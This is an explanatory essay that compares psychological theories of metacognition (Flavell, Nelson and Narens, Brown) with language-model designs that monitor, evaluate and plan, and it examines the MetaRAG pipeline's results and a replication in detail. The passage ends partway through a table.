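# Human metacognition as a design model for language models that monitor, evaluate and plan

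## Metacognition in psychology: knowledge, regulation and two levels of thought

Metacognition is the knowledge, monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mainly in memory, reading and schoolwork. Since about 2023, researchers have also used it as a design model for language models, the programs that generate the text in chatbots. Most of what they borrow comes from three psychological accounts published between 1979 and 1990.

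For example, a student with a history exam on Friday has to learn two chapters on the causes of wars and a list of forty peace treaties with their dates. Reading the chapters and memorising the dates are ordinary thinking. She uses metacognition when she expects the dates to be the hard part, notices on Wednesday that she hasn't absorbed a page, and rereads it.

### What the student knows and feels about her own thinking

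John Flavell, the developmental psychologist who coined the term "metacognition", described it in 1979 as four interacting components: metacognitive knowledge, metacognitive experiences, goals and strategies.

Metacognitive knowledge is the set of beliefs about learning that the student already holds when she sits down to study. Some are about people (she is bad with numbers and good at arguments), some about tasks (recalling a date in an exam is harder than picking it from a list), and some about strategies (testing herself helps her remember dates better than rereading them does). Later psychologists divided the same knowledge into declarative, procedural and conditional knowledge. *Metacognitive Theories* (Schraw and Moshman, 1995) describes these as knowing about things, knowing how to do them, and knowing when and why to do them.

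A metacognitive experience occurs while she is working, such as the feeling halfway through the second chapter that she is not following. To decide what to do, she has to interpret that feeling using what she already knows. She might conclude, perhaps, that she has lost track of the order of events and should draw a timeline. Her goal is to pass on Friday. She uses cognitive strategies, such as repeating the dates, to make progress, and metacognitive strategies, such as covering the list and testing herself, to check that progress. If a self-test goes badly, she may also revise her beliefs about which methods suit her, which changes her metacognitive knowledge.

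Oh and Gobet (2025) rewrote Flavell's account as an algorithm in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* and found that Flavell had not specified where the learner keeps a record of earlier attempts. A student who has failed four times to memorise the same six dates should change her method or give up on them, but she can only decide that if she remembers the failures.

### Two levels, with information flowing both ways

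Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, offered a simpler scheme. They divided thinking into an object level, which works on the task, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. When a student is studying, for example, this model tracks how the studying is going. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level ("I don't know these dates yet"). Information also flows down, which is called control, and can start, continue or stop an activity.

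Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. Someone who only speaks learns nothing about the other end, so control needs monitoring. Monitoring is possible without control, and they likened this to a spy who knows everything about a system but can change none of it. A student who realises that she does not know the dates but closes the book anyway is monitoring her learning without controlling it.

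Before she starts, the student decides how well she needs to know the material. Nelson and Narens called this the norm of study, and it includes an allowance for forgetting. Oh and Gobet express it as the target multiplied by one plus the expected loss. If she wants to know 80% of the dates on Friday and adds a fifth for what she expects to forget, she has to study until she knows 96%. She then makes a series of judgements about herself.

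| Judgement | When she makes it | What she judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Monday, before studying | Which treaties will be hard to learn, and which method would make them easier |
| Judgement of learning | During and after study | Whether a date she can recall now will still be there on Friday |
| Feeling of knowing | During study or in the exam, when a date will not come | Whether she knows it all the same, and would recognise or recall it later |
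| Confidence | After she has written an answer | Whether the answer is right |

Each judgement can inform a decision. Her judgements of ease of learning guide how she divides her time. When her judgement of learning for a treaty reaches the norm of study, she stops working on it. In the exam, a strong feeling of knowing keeps her searching for the date of the Peace of Westphalia. Nelson and his co-workers found that people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched for longer before giving up. Low confidence may stop her from writing down the answer she has found.

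Nelson and Narens reported that ease-of-learning judgements, judgements of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another, so they probably draw on different aspects of memory. A student who predicts well how easily she will learn something may still be a poor judge of her memory of it later.

The link between judgement and study time is less settled than the scheme suggests. Nelson's experiments showed that people spend longer on items they expect to be harder. Oh and Gobet turn this into a rule that makes each item's share of time inversely proportional to its judged ease. If the student rates one chapter 0.8 for ease and the other 0.2, the hard chapter gets four-fifths of her evening. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) argued that the idea behind such rules, that people work most on whatever is furthest from mastery, cannot explain later data. They proposed that learners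 instead favour a "region of proximal learning", the material just beyond what they have mastered. With one evening left, the student may do better to skip the treaties she is least likely to learn.

### Planning, monitoring and checking the outcome

Ann Brown, also a developmental psychologist, came to the subject through children's learning. In *Learning, Remembering, and Understanding*, Brown, Bransford and colleagues (1982) separated knowledge about thinking from the regulation of thinking. The knowledge is fairly stable, and people can usually put it into words, though it is often wrong. Regulation changes with the task and the situation, and people cannot always describe it.

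Regulation has three parts in their account. Planning comes before the work, when the student predicts how it will go and draws up a timetable. Monitoring happens during the work, as when she quizzes herself on Wednesday, finds she is unsure of the dates and moves an hour from the chapters to the list. Afterwards she checks the outcome by sitting a mock exam on Thursday night and considering her score and whether her method was worth the time. Brown expanded this account in a 1987 chapter. Schraw and Moshman cite that chapter and call the third part evaluation.

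Brown and her co-authors were uneasy about the word "metacognition". Writers on reading had begun to apply it to almost any strategic act, including picking out the main idea of a passage, which earlier researchers had simply called a strategy. Brown's group thought it was often hard to say which part of such an activity was "meta" and which was plain cognition. The same difficulty arises with software, where a designer can call almost any extra step metacognitive.

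Brown and colleagues also traced one root of the idea to computing. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists took from computer models of the mind the idea of an executive, a central process that selects routines, monitors their progress and decides when to stop. Brown and colleagues discussed planning programs such as the General Problem Solver, which worked backwards from a goal, and the later NOAH, which drew up an outline plan and adjusted it along the way. Engineers who now build a cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluation into a language model are therefore, to some extent, reusing an idea that psychology took from early artificial intelligence. Brown and colleagues also saw a problem with adopting this idea. An executive that can do all this is a lot like a little person inside the head, whose own thinking would also have to be explained.

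### Where the accounts disagree

On Monday evening, before the student has opened a book, she is planning in Brown's cycle. In Flavell's account, as Oh and Gobet read it, she is monitoring by recalling what she knows about herself and about history exams, and sensing how hard this one will be. In Nelson and Narens's account, she sets her norm of study, judges ease of learning and then draws up her plan, so her planning includes some monitoring. Some of this disagreement is about what "monitoring" means. Schraw and Moshman use the word for awareness during the task and count predictions made beforehand as planning, while Nelson and Narens would call the same predictions monitoring because they carry information up to the meta-level. Engineers who follow different accounts could therefore build the same step and give it different names.

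The accounts also differ on whether the parts occur in sequence. Brown's labels follow the order of a task, which makes her version the easiest to turn into a fixed sequence of program steps. In Nelson and Narens' scheme, monitoring and control both operate throughout, from before the first page to the last answer in the exam. Flavell's four components also influence one another continuously. Brown and her co-authors did not treat the order as strict, since they described people who plan in the middle of acting. In one study they discuss, adults scheduled a day of errands without enough time to do them all. The good planners moved flexibly between the overall plan and the details, and made more decisions about how to plan.

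According to Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, Flavell and his colleague Henry Wellman regarded metacognition in 1975 as a form of social cognition, in which a student judges her own memory by applying to herself the ideas about minds that she applies to other people. On that view, children should lack metacognition until about the age of five, when they begin to attribute mental states to themselves. But the kind of feedback loop Nelson and Narens described does not need such ideas, and there is evidence that very young children manage without them. Proust reports that 20-month-olds turned selectively to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was. Three-year-olds did better on memory trials they had chosen to take than on trials they had tried to skip. Critics reply that simple learning from rewards could produce such behaviour.

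Brown and colleagues wrote that "it depends" whether metacognition is conscious, and one experiment they describe shows why. Children aged eight and eleven read a sentence about a man in a chair watching his hair get shorter, which made sense under a title about a visit to the barber but not under one about the dentist. Both age groups slowed down at the odd sentence, but far more of the eleven-year-olds could say that something was wrong. The younger children had detected the problem as they read but did not know what to make of the signal.

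Practice may explain part of the disagreement. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, argues that people begin with explicit, effortful strategies for managing their own thinking, and that repetition makes these strategies automatic. A student who has to remind herself to self-test this year may do it next year without noticing. This would explain how she can regulate her studying well but describe it badly, although it does not explain how infants manage their thinking without explicit strategies to begin from.

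### How well people judge themselves

Psychologists usually study metacognition by collecting a judgement and comparing it with what the person then does. For example, they ask a student how likely she is to recall a date, and test her on it later. Nelson and Narens compared this use of introspection to the way an optics researcher examines a telescope to find out where it distorts, rather than trusting the view through it. Other methods include questionnaires, reading times and recordings of people thinking aloud. Brown and colleagues noted that people who think aloud tend to fall silent just when the problem gets difficult, and had even less faith in questions about how someone would act in an imaginary situation.

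The distortions in people's judgements of their own memory are large. In one of Nelson's experiments, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, then recalled 49%. Nelson and Narens reported that people are usually, though not always, overconfident about answers they have already given. One source of error is that an item a student has just read is still in short-term memory, so it feels learned. In Nelson and Narens's early results, judgements of later recall were more accurate when made after a brief delay.

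People's judgements about their own memory can be consistent without being accurate. When Nelson and Narens began their experiments in 1976, people gave very consistent feelings of knowing about pairs of numbers and words they had seen once, but these feelings barely predicted what they would recognise. A later experiment suggested that the pairs had never properly reached long-term memory. Among people tested immediately after seeing each pair once, 63% made judgements that pointed in the right direction, a share the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The share was 86% among people who had learned each pair well enough to recall it once and were tested three weeks later.

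Proust describes how ease can also mislead people who reason in a hurry, because an answer seems correct when it comes smoothly. She also reports that a person's confidence in a two-choice question predicts how many other people will pick the same answer, whether or not it is right. If most of the class believes a wrong date for a treaty, the student is likely to be confident in that date too. Psychologists measure overconfidence separately from how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because a person's confidence can distinguish them perfectly and still be too high overall.

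Poor monitoring can still be useful, because people act on it and it improves. Schraw and Moshman call monitoring ability "quite poor" in children and even in adults, but they report a training study with ten- to twelve-year-olds. One group learned methods for solving computer problems, a second learned the same methods and how to monitor its own work, and a third had no training. The second group solved more of the difficult problems than the other two.

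### Terms for language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and it produces an answer one small piece at a time. The prompt is the text it receives, including the question and any instructions or background. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write out long working by default. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, which would make the student's Friday exam an open-book one. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's internal numerical settings, so its effects carry over to later questions, whereas an instruction in a prompt, such as a request to check the answer, affects only that exchange.

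## What it means to borrow the model, and the argument for doing so

An engineer who makes a language model check its own answers and calls this "metacognition" could be making any of three claims. The naming claim is that the word fits because the checking does what Nelson and Narens called monitoring. The design claim is that systems get better when engineers copy the way people regulate their thinking. The attribution claim is that the model itself has metacognition, meaning that it has and uses some knowledge of its own processing. Papers in this field often shift from one claim to another, although each can be true when the other two are false.

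A loop can count as metacognitive without improving a model's answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large language models (LLMs), describes work by Advani on prompts that tell small reasoning models to reflect on their working. Models with fewer than roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (internal numerical settings) corrected some errors but introduced new ones, and the prompts could make them perform worse overall. The result gives no evidence that the models could distinguish sound steps from unsound ones.

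The design claim can also hold by itself. The same survey reports that a probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal signals, improved decisions about when the model should use an outside tool. Separating monitoring from the task helped, but the judgement came from the probe. If metacognition means knowledge of one's *own* thinking, the word does not strictly apply to one program reading another.

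Ackerman tested only whether models have metacognition, using tests adapted from research on animals, which have to show what they know by acting on it. Models could sometimes anticipate the answers they would give and use that knowledge in a game. Ackerman had not added an explicit metacognitive loop to the models or copied anything from people to improve them.

Psychologists still disagree about whether to attribute metacognition to animals. Pigeons will seek out information that makes a difficult discrimination easier, which may mean that they notice what they do not know, but they cannot report what they notice. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, treat machine metacognition as a question about function, which experiments can address, and separate it from whether machines have experiences. They would not attribute metacognition to every device that monitors itself. If a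 subsystem in a self-driving car supervises the car's operation and reports errors but cannot change what the car does, they regard its monitoring as passive, like that of Nelson and Narens's spy.

### A word that covers too much

Brown's group complained that the word "metacognition" was used loosely, and the complaint applies to language models too. In a July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues report that researchers often use it for plain loops in which a model reflects on an answer and revises it, which are only loosely connected to the psychology. Some researchers define metacognition as the ability to judge one's competence from internal signals, while others define it as a model's belief that it knows something, whether or not the belief is correct. Fleig-Goldstein's related notion of "meta-reflection" is stricter, and requires observable signs that a model changes its strategy when the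 task changes and would otherwise do worse. The survey adopts a broad definition so that it can cover the whole field.

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, also find the term unstable, but they want to define it more precisely and build on it. They argue that researchers should explain and evaluate an AI system's output together with its capacity to regulate its own activity. They define that capacity by what it does, without assuming conscious introspection. This is their answer to the objection that the word "metacognition" makes machines sound human.

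Under their definition, written working, an uncertainty estimate or a retrieved document becomes metacognitive only when the system uses it as a signal of how the task is going and acts on that signal. A pipeline that looks something up because its confidence is low meets this condition, but a model that writes "let me double-check" and then repeats its answer regardless of what the check finds does not.

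Ji and colleagues then extend the framework well beyond the model. In their main example, an automated system refuses someone a loan and calculates that a certain rise in income would have changed the decision. Before advising the person to earn more, the system should assess whether the rise is feasible, then decide whether to give the advice, qualify it, pass the case on or say nothing. The interface, the lender's procedures and the people answerable for the decision all help determine whether this process works. The framework is a sensible checklist for designers, but it is hard to test scientifically because almost any safeguard around a model could count as part of its metacognition. The paper contains no experiments.

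### The design argument

Most of the engineering work depends on the design claim, and the case for it has four premises:

1. Regulating their thinking helps people.
2. Language models fail as if such regulation were missing.
3. The benefit comes from the functional arrangement (which information goes where, and what it changes) and not from the biology.
4. Prompts, added modules or training can reproduce that arrangement in a language model.

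There is reasonable evidence that regulation helps people. According to Liu and colleagues, metacognition correlates strongly with academic performance, although able students may just be better at both. The training study that Schraw and Moshman describe is better evidence, because it tested what lessons in monitoring added to lessons in problem-solving.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulation might matter most where no method guarantees the right answer. In one example, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. The rules "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" are both sensible, but here they conflict, so she needs a way to choose between them. She also needs to notice which facts she is missing and check that her decision is not absurd. Johnson and colleagues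 think AI systems are especially weak at this kind of regulation, and expect better metacognition to make them more reliable in unfamiliar situations. Their case rests more on analysis and analogy than on experiments with machines.

### Do models fail because monitoring is missing?

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024; since revised to include research from 2026) is the most developed attempt to trace models' failures to missing metacognitive regulation. The three psychologists borrow the concept of metacognitive myopia from Klaus Fiedler, also a psychologist, who argued that people use the information in front of them quite accurately but are almost blind to where it came from and whether it is valid. Scholten and colleagues find five symptoms of this myopia in language models.

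| Symptom | What goes wrong | Illustration | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of source validity | False text shapes the model as readily as true text | Misinformation from the web reappears in answers | Documented |
| Susceptibility to repetition | Copies of a claim count as further evidence for it | Old pandemic advice on many websites outweighs newer advice on a few | Documented |
| Base-rate neglect | The model ignores how the evidence was selected | Programming forums contain few posts saying "I don't know", so the model invents a function | Documented |
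| Lure of popularity | The option with more text about it wins | Leonardo outranks Raphael and Michelangelo | Mostly predicted |
| Confusion of levels | A pattern in a whole group gets applied to its parts, or the reverse | A trend across Western regions is the opposite of the trend within the EU and within the US | Mostly predicted |

The last column follows Scholten and colleagues' own grading of the symptoms, and several of the illustrations are hypothetical.

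Another of their hypothetical cases shows how a model could process evidence correctly and still mislead. Suppose people have written twice as much praise and twice as much criticism of a governing party as of the opposition. A voter who asks a model about the advantages of each party will get an answer that favours the government, because there is more praise of it. A voter who asks about disadvantages will get an answer that favours the opposition. Both answers reflect the available text, but the model has failed to detect that the wording of the question determined which evidence it used.

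The main rival explanation is simpler, namely that models reproduce the biases in the human-written text they are trained on. Another is that the people who rate models' answers during training add their own biases. Scholten and colleagues accept that both happen, but say that copying does not explain which biases appear, why they persist across different models, or why some seem peculiar to models. They cite findings that models associate "he" with high-status jobs such as doctor three to six times as readily as "she", a bigger gap than in actual employment. This doesn't refute the copying account, because the training text could already exaggerate the gap.

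The two accounts are also closer than they first appear. Scholten and colleagues trace the biases to skewed samples of text, and use missing monitoring only to explain why nothing corrects them. If skewed text is the origin, cleaner training data might remove much of the problem without any monitoring. They reply that cleaning helps but is not enough, because users keep putting models in situations that no developer could have checked in advance. They suggest an experiment that could help settle this, in which a model's biases are measured before and after adding a monitor aimed at the five symptoms. For the monitor, they propose but have not tested a "think-quiet protocol", a hidden record in which the model notes what its draft answer rests on and which symptoms threaten it before replying.

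A further difficulty for the design argument is that people have metacognition and are still prone to myopia. Scholten and colleagues say that few remedies for it are known in people. Copying human metacognition faithfully could therefore copy the myopia too. To remove these symptoms, a monitor would have to track sources and repetition better than people usually do.

### Does the arrangement carry over to a machine?

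Johnson and colleagues doubt that a wise machine would necessarily think like a wise person, because much of human metacognition exists to economise on scarce mental resources. A student with one evening to revise has to choose what to study, but a program can attempt the same question twenty times in parallel and compare the results, so it may have less need to ration its effort. But they also point out that computing costs money, and that rules of thumb help machines as well as people when information is incomplete. The case for copying people is therefore strongest when the machine is short of the same things, such as time or reliable information.

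It is also unclear what engineers should copy. Psychological accounts disagree about where monitoring happens and whether it is conscious. Johnson and colleagues describe two views of how people explain their own thinking. People may report the strategies that guided them, or they may look back at what they did and infer a plausible story. If most explanations are inferred this way, they are a poor guide for designing a machine.

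Another objection is that in many of these systems the same network does the task and monitors how well it is done. This need not be fatal, since the object level and the meta-level are roles, and a single human brain fills both. But a network that has learned a false date may also use that date to check its own answer. Scholten and colleagues concede that a model's judgement of its own confidence could be myopic too, particularly on questions unlike those it was trained on. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) cites experiments by Stechly and co-workers in which models got worse when they criticised their own answers, partly because they rejected correct ones and invented faults, although reliable outside checkers did help.

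So the monitor needs some information that the process it monitors did not use. An outside checker can supply it, and sometimes the network itself can. Oh notes that the probabilities a model assigns to its own words usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states when asked.

Human monitoring is also an odd thing to imitate, because people often judge their own memory badly. A poor monitor can still be useful if its warnings are right often enough and false alarms do little harm. That is a reason to have a machine monitor itself, but it leaves open whether the machine should do so the way people do.

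It is unclear whether engineers can reproduce this arrangement. A model will write reflective sentences when prompted, but Liu and colleagues report that such reflection often has little effect on the model's confidence. They also report that even when a model's internal signals predict how it will perform, it often fails to adjust what it does. In those cases the model has a kind of monitoring that isn't connected to control. Training has had some success in a narrower area. One method in the survey rewards a model partly for judging its own performance accurately, which brought its expressed uncertainty closer to its internal uncertainty.

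### The same design without the psychology

Computer scientists had already worked out a way to regulate thinking, known as metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed an influential version around 1990. They treated each further step of thought as something to pay for, and asked whether it was worth the price. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, state the rule in this form:

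value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − value of the best action now − cost of thinking

Suppose a program has to choose between two answers, A and B, and gives A a 60% chance of being right. A correct answer is worth one point, so answering A now scores 0.6 on average. The program estimates that more thinking has an even chance of raising A's probability to 90% or lowering it to 30%. If it fell to 30%, the program would switch to B, which would then have a 70% chance of being right. The average score after thinking would be half of 0.9 plus half of 0.7, or 0.8. Thinking therefore gains 0.2 points, and is worthwhile if the time and computation it uses are worth less than that. If more thinking could only move A's probability to 70% or 50%, the program would have no reason to switch and would gain nothing, so it should answer at once even though it is still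 unsure.

De Sabbata and colleagues turned this rule into a training method. They had a model write four workings for each question and scored each by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. They kept the workings that scored above the average for that question, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process for five rounds. Two small models trained this way wrote 23% and 32% less than versions trained with an existing method that rewarded only correct answers, and were at least as accurate. The models also wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones, as a student does when she regulates her effort.

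This result weakens the case that engineers need psychology, because a calculation of costs and benefits produced behaviour that looks metacognitive. But De Sabbata and colleagues write that their method was inspired by the work of psychologists, who had taken metareasoning from AI to explain how people ration their thinking.

A program must also estimate how much further thought is likely to help before it can calculate the value of that thought, and the rule does not include a way to make this estimate. Psychology offers some candidates. Oh and Gobet describe a model of memory by Callaway and colleagues in which the feeling of knowing indicates whether a search is likely to succeed, and so whether to continue. In that model, the cost–benefit calculation explains why this psychological signal is useful.

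### Taking inspiration and translating

Engineers can use psychology as inspiration, as when someone notices that people plan before they act and adds a planning step to a prompt. After that, the theory plays no further part, and the engineer can change the step in any way that improves the results. Oh and Gobet use the theory more literally, turning each of its terms, such as the feeling of difficulty or the norm of study, into part of an algorithm they call Monitor-Generate-Verify. They take these psychological concepts as given, whereas metareasoning derives the behaviour from the computational resources that reasoning uses.

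Borrowing the model is attractive because a formal translation turns a psychological theory into a hypothesis about machines. Oh built a version of Flavell's account and admits that its parts are not technically new and that running existing planning and checking methods in sequence would come close to it. Oh sees the novelty in testing whether a theory of human thinking can serve directly as a design. In a first trial, on 659 school arithmetic problems with one small model, Oh's version got 75% right, against 68% and 67% for two methods that begin without assessing the problem. The comparison does not show whether Flavell's ideas or the additional steps made the difference.

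Turning Flavell's model into a program also requires a good deal of invention. Flavell did not say how hard a problem has to feel before someone should think longer. Oh's program rates difficulty from 0 to 1 and, in proportion to that rating, allows 400 to 800 tokens (small pieces of text). It stops when the average score it gives its own answer reaches 0.85. Its list of strategies came from a different model, GPT-4, and the program has almost nothing corresponding to Flavell's knowledge of oneself as a thinker.

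Oh and Gobet had to make similar choices with Nelson and Narens's theory. In their algorithm, the confidence needed to accept an answer falls as the search goes on. They made it fall exponentially, although the original theory does not specify a curve, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot explain why the fall should be exponential rather than, say, linear. Whether a program built this way succeeds or fails, the reason may be one of these added details rather than the psychology.

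## Monitoring, evaluating and planning in one question-answering pipeline

Oh built a program by translating a psychological theory term by term. A year earlier, in *Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) had borrowed only the outline of monitoring, evaluating and planning. These became the three stages of MetaRAG, a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipeline, and each was built mostly from existing components. MetaRAG is designed for multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on facts from two or more documents.

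The design grew out of a small study of why such systems fail. Ten graduate students took 100 questions from HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia, and judged whether a language model could answer each one from memory and whether five retrieved passages contained enough to answer it. Zhou and colleagues then ran two existing retrieval methods on the same questions. Both struggled when neither the model's memory nor the passages were adequate. They did better when one was adequate and best when both were, but even then they made some mistakes. Zhou and colleagues attributed the failures to missing knowledge, conflicting knowledge and faulty reasoning, and gave MetaRAG a remedy for each.

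### One question through the three stages

Suppose someone asks, "In which city was the diplomat who drafted the Treaty of Velmar born?" (The treaty, the people and the scores in this example are invented.) The pipeline searches Wikipedia for the question q and puts the five best passages, D, into a prompt. The main model, GPT-3.5, then produces an answer:

y = LLM(D, q)

The search has found an article about the treaty, which names its author as Anna Orlec, but nothing about Orlec herself. GPT-3.5 answers "Velmar".

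In the monitoring stage, a much smaller model reads the same passages and gives its own answer, y′. Zhou and colleagues call it the expert model. It has 0.77 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned to answer questions, including HotpotQA's. Another program converts each answer into a vector X, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The similarity is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A threshold k, normally 0.4, decides what happens next:

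if cos(X_y, X_y′) < k, evaluate the answer; otherwise, output it

Here the expert model answers "Anna Orlec". The similarity is 0.1, so the pipeline moves on to evaluating.

Evaluating starts with two yes-or-no checks. With a new prompt, GPT-3.5 acts as a critic and assesses whether it could answer reliably from its own knowledge. A separate program, trained to detect whether one text follows from another, checks whether the passages are sufficient and returns f(D, q) = 1 or 0. In this case both checks are negative. GPT-3.5 also compares its answer with descriptions and examples of three common errors: incomplete reasoning, redundancy (saying too much) and misreading an ambiguous question.

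The two checks give four possible conditions, and planning means applying the remedy for the one that holds.

| Model's own knowledge | Retrieved passages | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough | Not enough | Missing knowledge | Write a new query and search again |
| Not enough | Enough | Conflicting knowledge | Answer only from the passages |
| Enough | Not enough | Conflicting knowledge | Ignore the passages |
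| Enough | Enough | Faulty reasoning | Recheck unsupported statements and follow advice about the error |

Since both sources are inadequate, the pipeline prompts GPT-3.5 to name what it still needs to look up. GPT-3.5 names Orlec's birthplace, and the search adds a biography saying she was born in Tarn and grew up in Besk. GPT-3.5 now answers "Besk" and the expert model answers "Tarn". The similarity is 0.3, so evaluation runs again. The passages are now sufficient but the model's own knowledge is not, so the pipeline prompts GPT-3.5 to use only the passages. GPT-3.5 then answers "Tarn", the two models' answers match, and the pipeline outputs that answer.

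If GPT-3.5 had also claimed to know the answer, the pipeline would have blamed its reasoning. It would then have tested every statement s in the answer against the passages and collected the unsupported ones:

S = {s : f(D, s) = 0}

GPT-3.5 would have reconsidered these and dropped any it was not confident about. It would also have written itself advice based on the error list, perhaps to distinguish where people were born from where they grew up. When no listed error applies, the advice is to think step by step.

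### How much of this is metacognition?

The monitoring stage compares GPT-3.5's answer with another model's. Zhou and colleagues found that answers were more likely to be right when the two models agreed, so the comparison is useful. But it doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 can assess its own reasoning, and it misses any error that both models make. Proust described a similar weakness in people, who feel surer of answers that others would share, whether or not those answers are right.

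Zhou and colleagues tried three other models as monitors, two of them general language models. They took the results from those two as a sign that language models could supervise themselves, but neither was GPT-3.5, so one model was still checking another. The pipeline scored between 39.8% and 42.8% with all four monitors. It scored highest with the two small models trained for question answering.

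GPT-3.5 judges whether its own knowledge is enough, but only after it has searched and answered. In Nelson and Narens's account, a quick feeling of knowing comes first and determines whether a person searches memory at all. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a later system that follows this order. Its model rates its feeling of knowing in a first stage, before it is allowed to solve the problem.

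Of the terms MetaRAG borrows from psychology, "planning" fits least well. In Brown's account a learner plans before starting, whereas MetaRAG starts every question the same way and "plans" only after the monitor has rejected an answer. Its remedies are closer to what Nelson and Narens called control, since they direct what GPT-3.5 does next. The pipeline also picks each remedy from a fixed table, so it does not work out a strategy. Zhou and colleagues use two other terms differently from psychologists. They call the two knowledge checks "procedural knowledge", which in psychology means knowing how to carry out strategies, and the error list "declarative knowledge", which means knowing facts about oneself as a thinker.

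### The results in 2024

Zhou and colleagues tested MetaRAG on 500 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultihopQA, another collection based on Wikipedia. They used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Their main measure was exact match, the percentage of answers worded exactly like the reference answer.

MetaRAG's closest comparison was with *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), in which one model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model writes a note about what went wrong. The next attempt begins with the last few notes, so Reflexion keeps the kind of record that Oh and Gobet found missing from Flavell's account. MetaRAG scored 37.8% on HotpotQA against Reflexion's 30.0%, and 42.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA against 31.8%.

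It is unclear how good this version of Reflexion was. When Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 HotpotQA questions, they compared each attempt with the reference answer and told the system whether it was right. That signal is not available in ordinary use, and Zhou and colleagues do not say what their version used instead.

Exact match may also overstate MetaRAG's lead. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question about which of two films had the director who died later. By the second round MetaRAG had named the right film, but in a full sentence. The monitor scored this answer 0.47 and failed it, even though the stated threshold was 0.4. The critic called the answer redundant, and the third round cut it down to the title. The shorter answer added no information, but exact match would have counted it as right and the earlier one as wrong. This cannot explain the whole lead,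 because MetaRAG also beat Reflexion by 8.0 points in recall on 2WikiMultihopQA. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the system's answer, so extra words do not reduce it.

The threshold study suggests that the gains had another source. At k = 0.2, the pipeline evaluated only about 15% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions and output its first answer to the rest, yet it scored 38.0%, compared with 18.8% for ordinary retrieval with a single search. Evaluation could have added at most about 15 points, even if it had corrected a wrong answer every time, so MetaRAG's first answers must have scored at least 23%. Since they were already better than the baseline's answers, the comparison with ordinary retrieval overstates what the loop contributed. The first answers may have been better because Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write several chains of thought and take a vote.

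Raising the threshold sent more questions to evaluation. The score peaked at 42.8% with k = 0.4, then fell to 42.0% at 0.6 and 41.4% at 0.8, where the pipeline evaluated 84% of questions. The average time per question rose from 5.4 seconds at k = 0.2 to 11.8 seconds at 0.8. Zhou and colleagues compare the decline in score to people overthinking easy questions. That may be right, since each false alarm creates a chance of changing a correct answer, but the difference between 0.4 and 0.8 is only seven questions out of 500.

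Allowing more rounds made little difference either. The pipeline scored 42.8% with a limit of two rounds and 43.4% with a limit of five. Zhou and colleagues suggest that two rounds are usually enough because most 2WikiMultihopQA questions need two sources. A later system, described in *MEGRAG* (2026), finished about 98% of questions from that collection within two rounds.

### Which part does the work?

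Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the evaluating stage and ran the 2WikiMultihopQA questions again.

| What they removed | Exact match (%) | Correct answers lost, out of 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.8 | – |
| Check of the model's own knowledge | 41.4 | 7 |
| Check of the retrieved passages | 37.4 | 27 |
| Both knowledge checks | 30.6 | 61 |
| "Incomplete reasoning" from the error list | 41.2 | 8 |
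| "Redundancy" from the error list | 41.6 | 6 |
| "Misread ambiguity" from the error list | 41.2 | 8 |
| The whole error list | 40.6 | 11 |

The passage check matters more than any other single part. It is also among the least introspective, because a separate program examines the documents without involving GPT-3.5's thinking. Asking GPT-3.5 about its own knowledge is the step that most resembles human metacognition, but it accounts for only seven questions.

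With both checks removed, MetaRAG answered 61 fewer questions correctly, a much larger drop than the 34 lost by removing each in turn. This is probably because the pipeline can use either check to detect when it needs another search. With neither check, MetaRAG still had its error list but scored slightly below the 31.8% of Reflexion, an older method. Criticizing the answer therefore worked no better in MetaRAG than in Reflexion.

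Much of the benefit might then come from the second search, whatever prompts it. Other methods in the comparison also searched repeatedly, but none scored above Reflexion's 31.8%, which suggests that repeated searching is not enough by itself. However, those methods may also have started from weaker first answers. Zhou and colleagues did not run the fairer test of MetaRAG with a second search for every question.

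The diagnoses were also often wrong. The check of the model's own knowledge matched the human judges' verdicts 76% of the time, and the check of the passages 84%. The pipeline would have picked the right row of the remedy table for between 60% and 76% of questions, depending on how much the two checks' errors overlapped.

### The 2026 replication

Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rebuilt MetaRAG and the systems it was compared with, then tested them on new samples of 500 questions from each collection. MetaRAG still had the highest exact-match score, but by a much smaller margin.

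| Method | HotpotQA, 2024 | HotpotQA, 2026 | 2WikiMultihopQA, 2024 | 2WikiMultihopQA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
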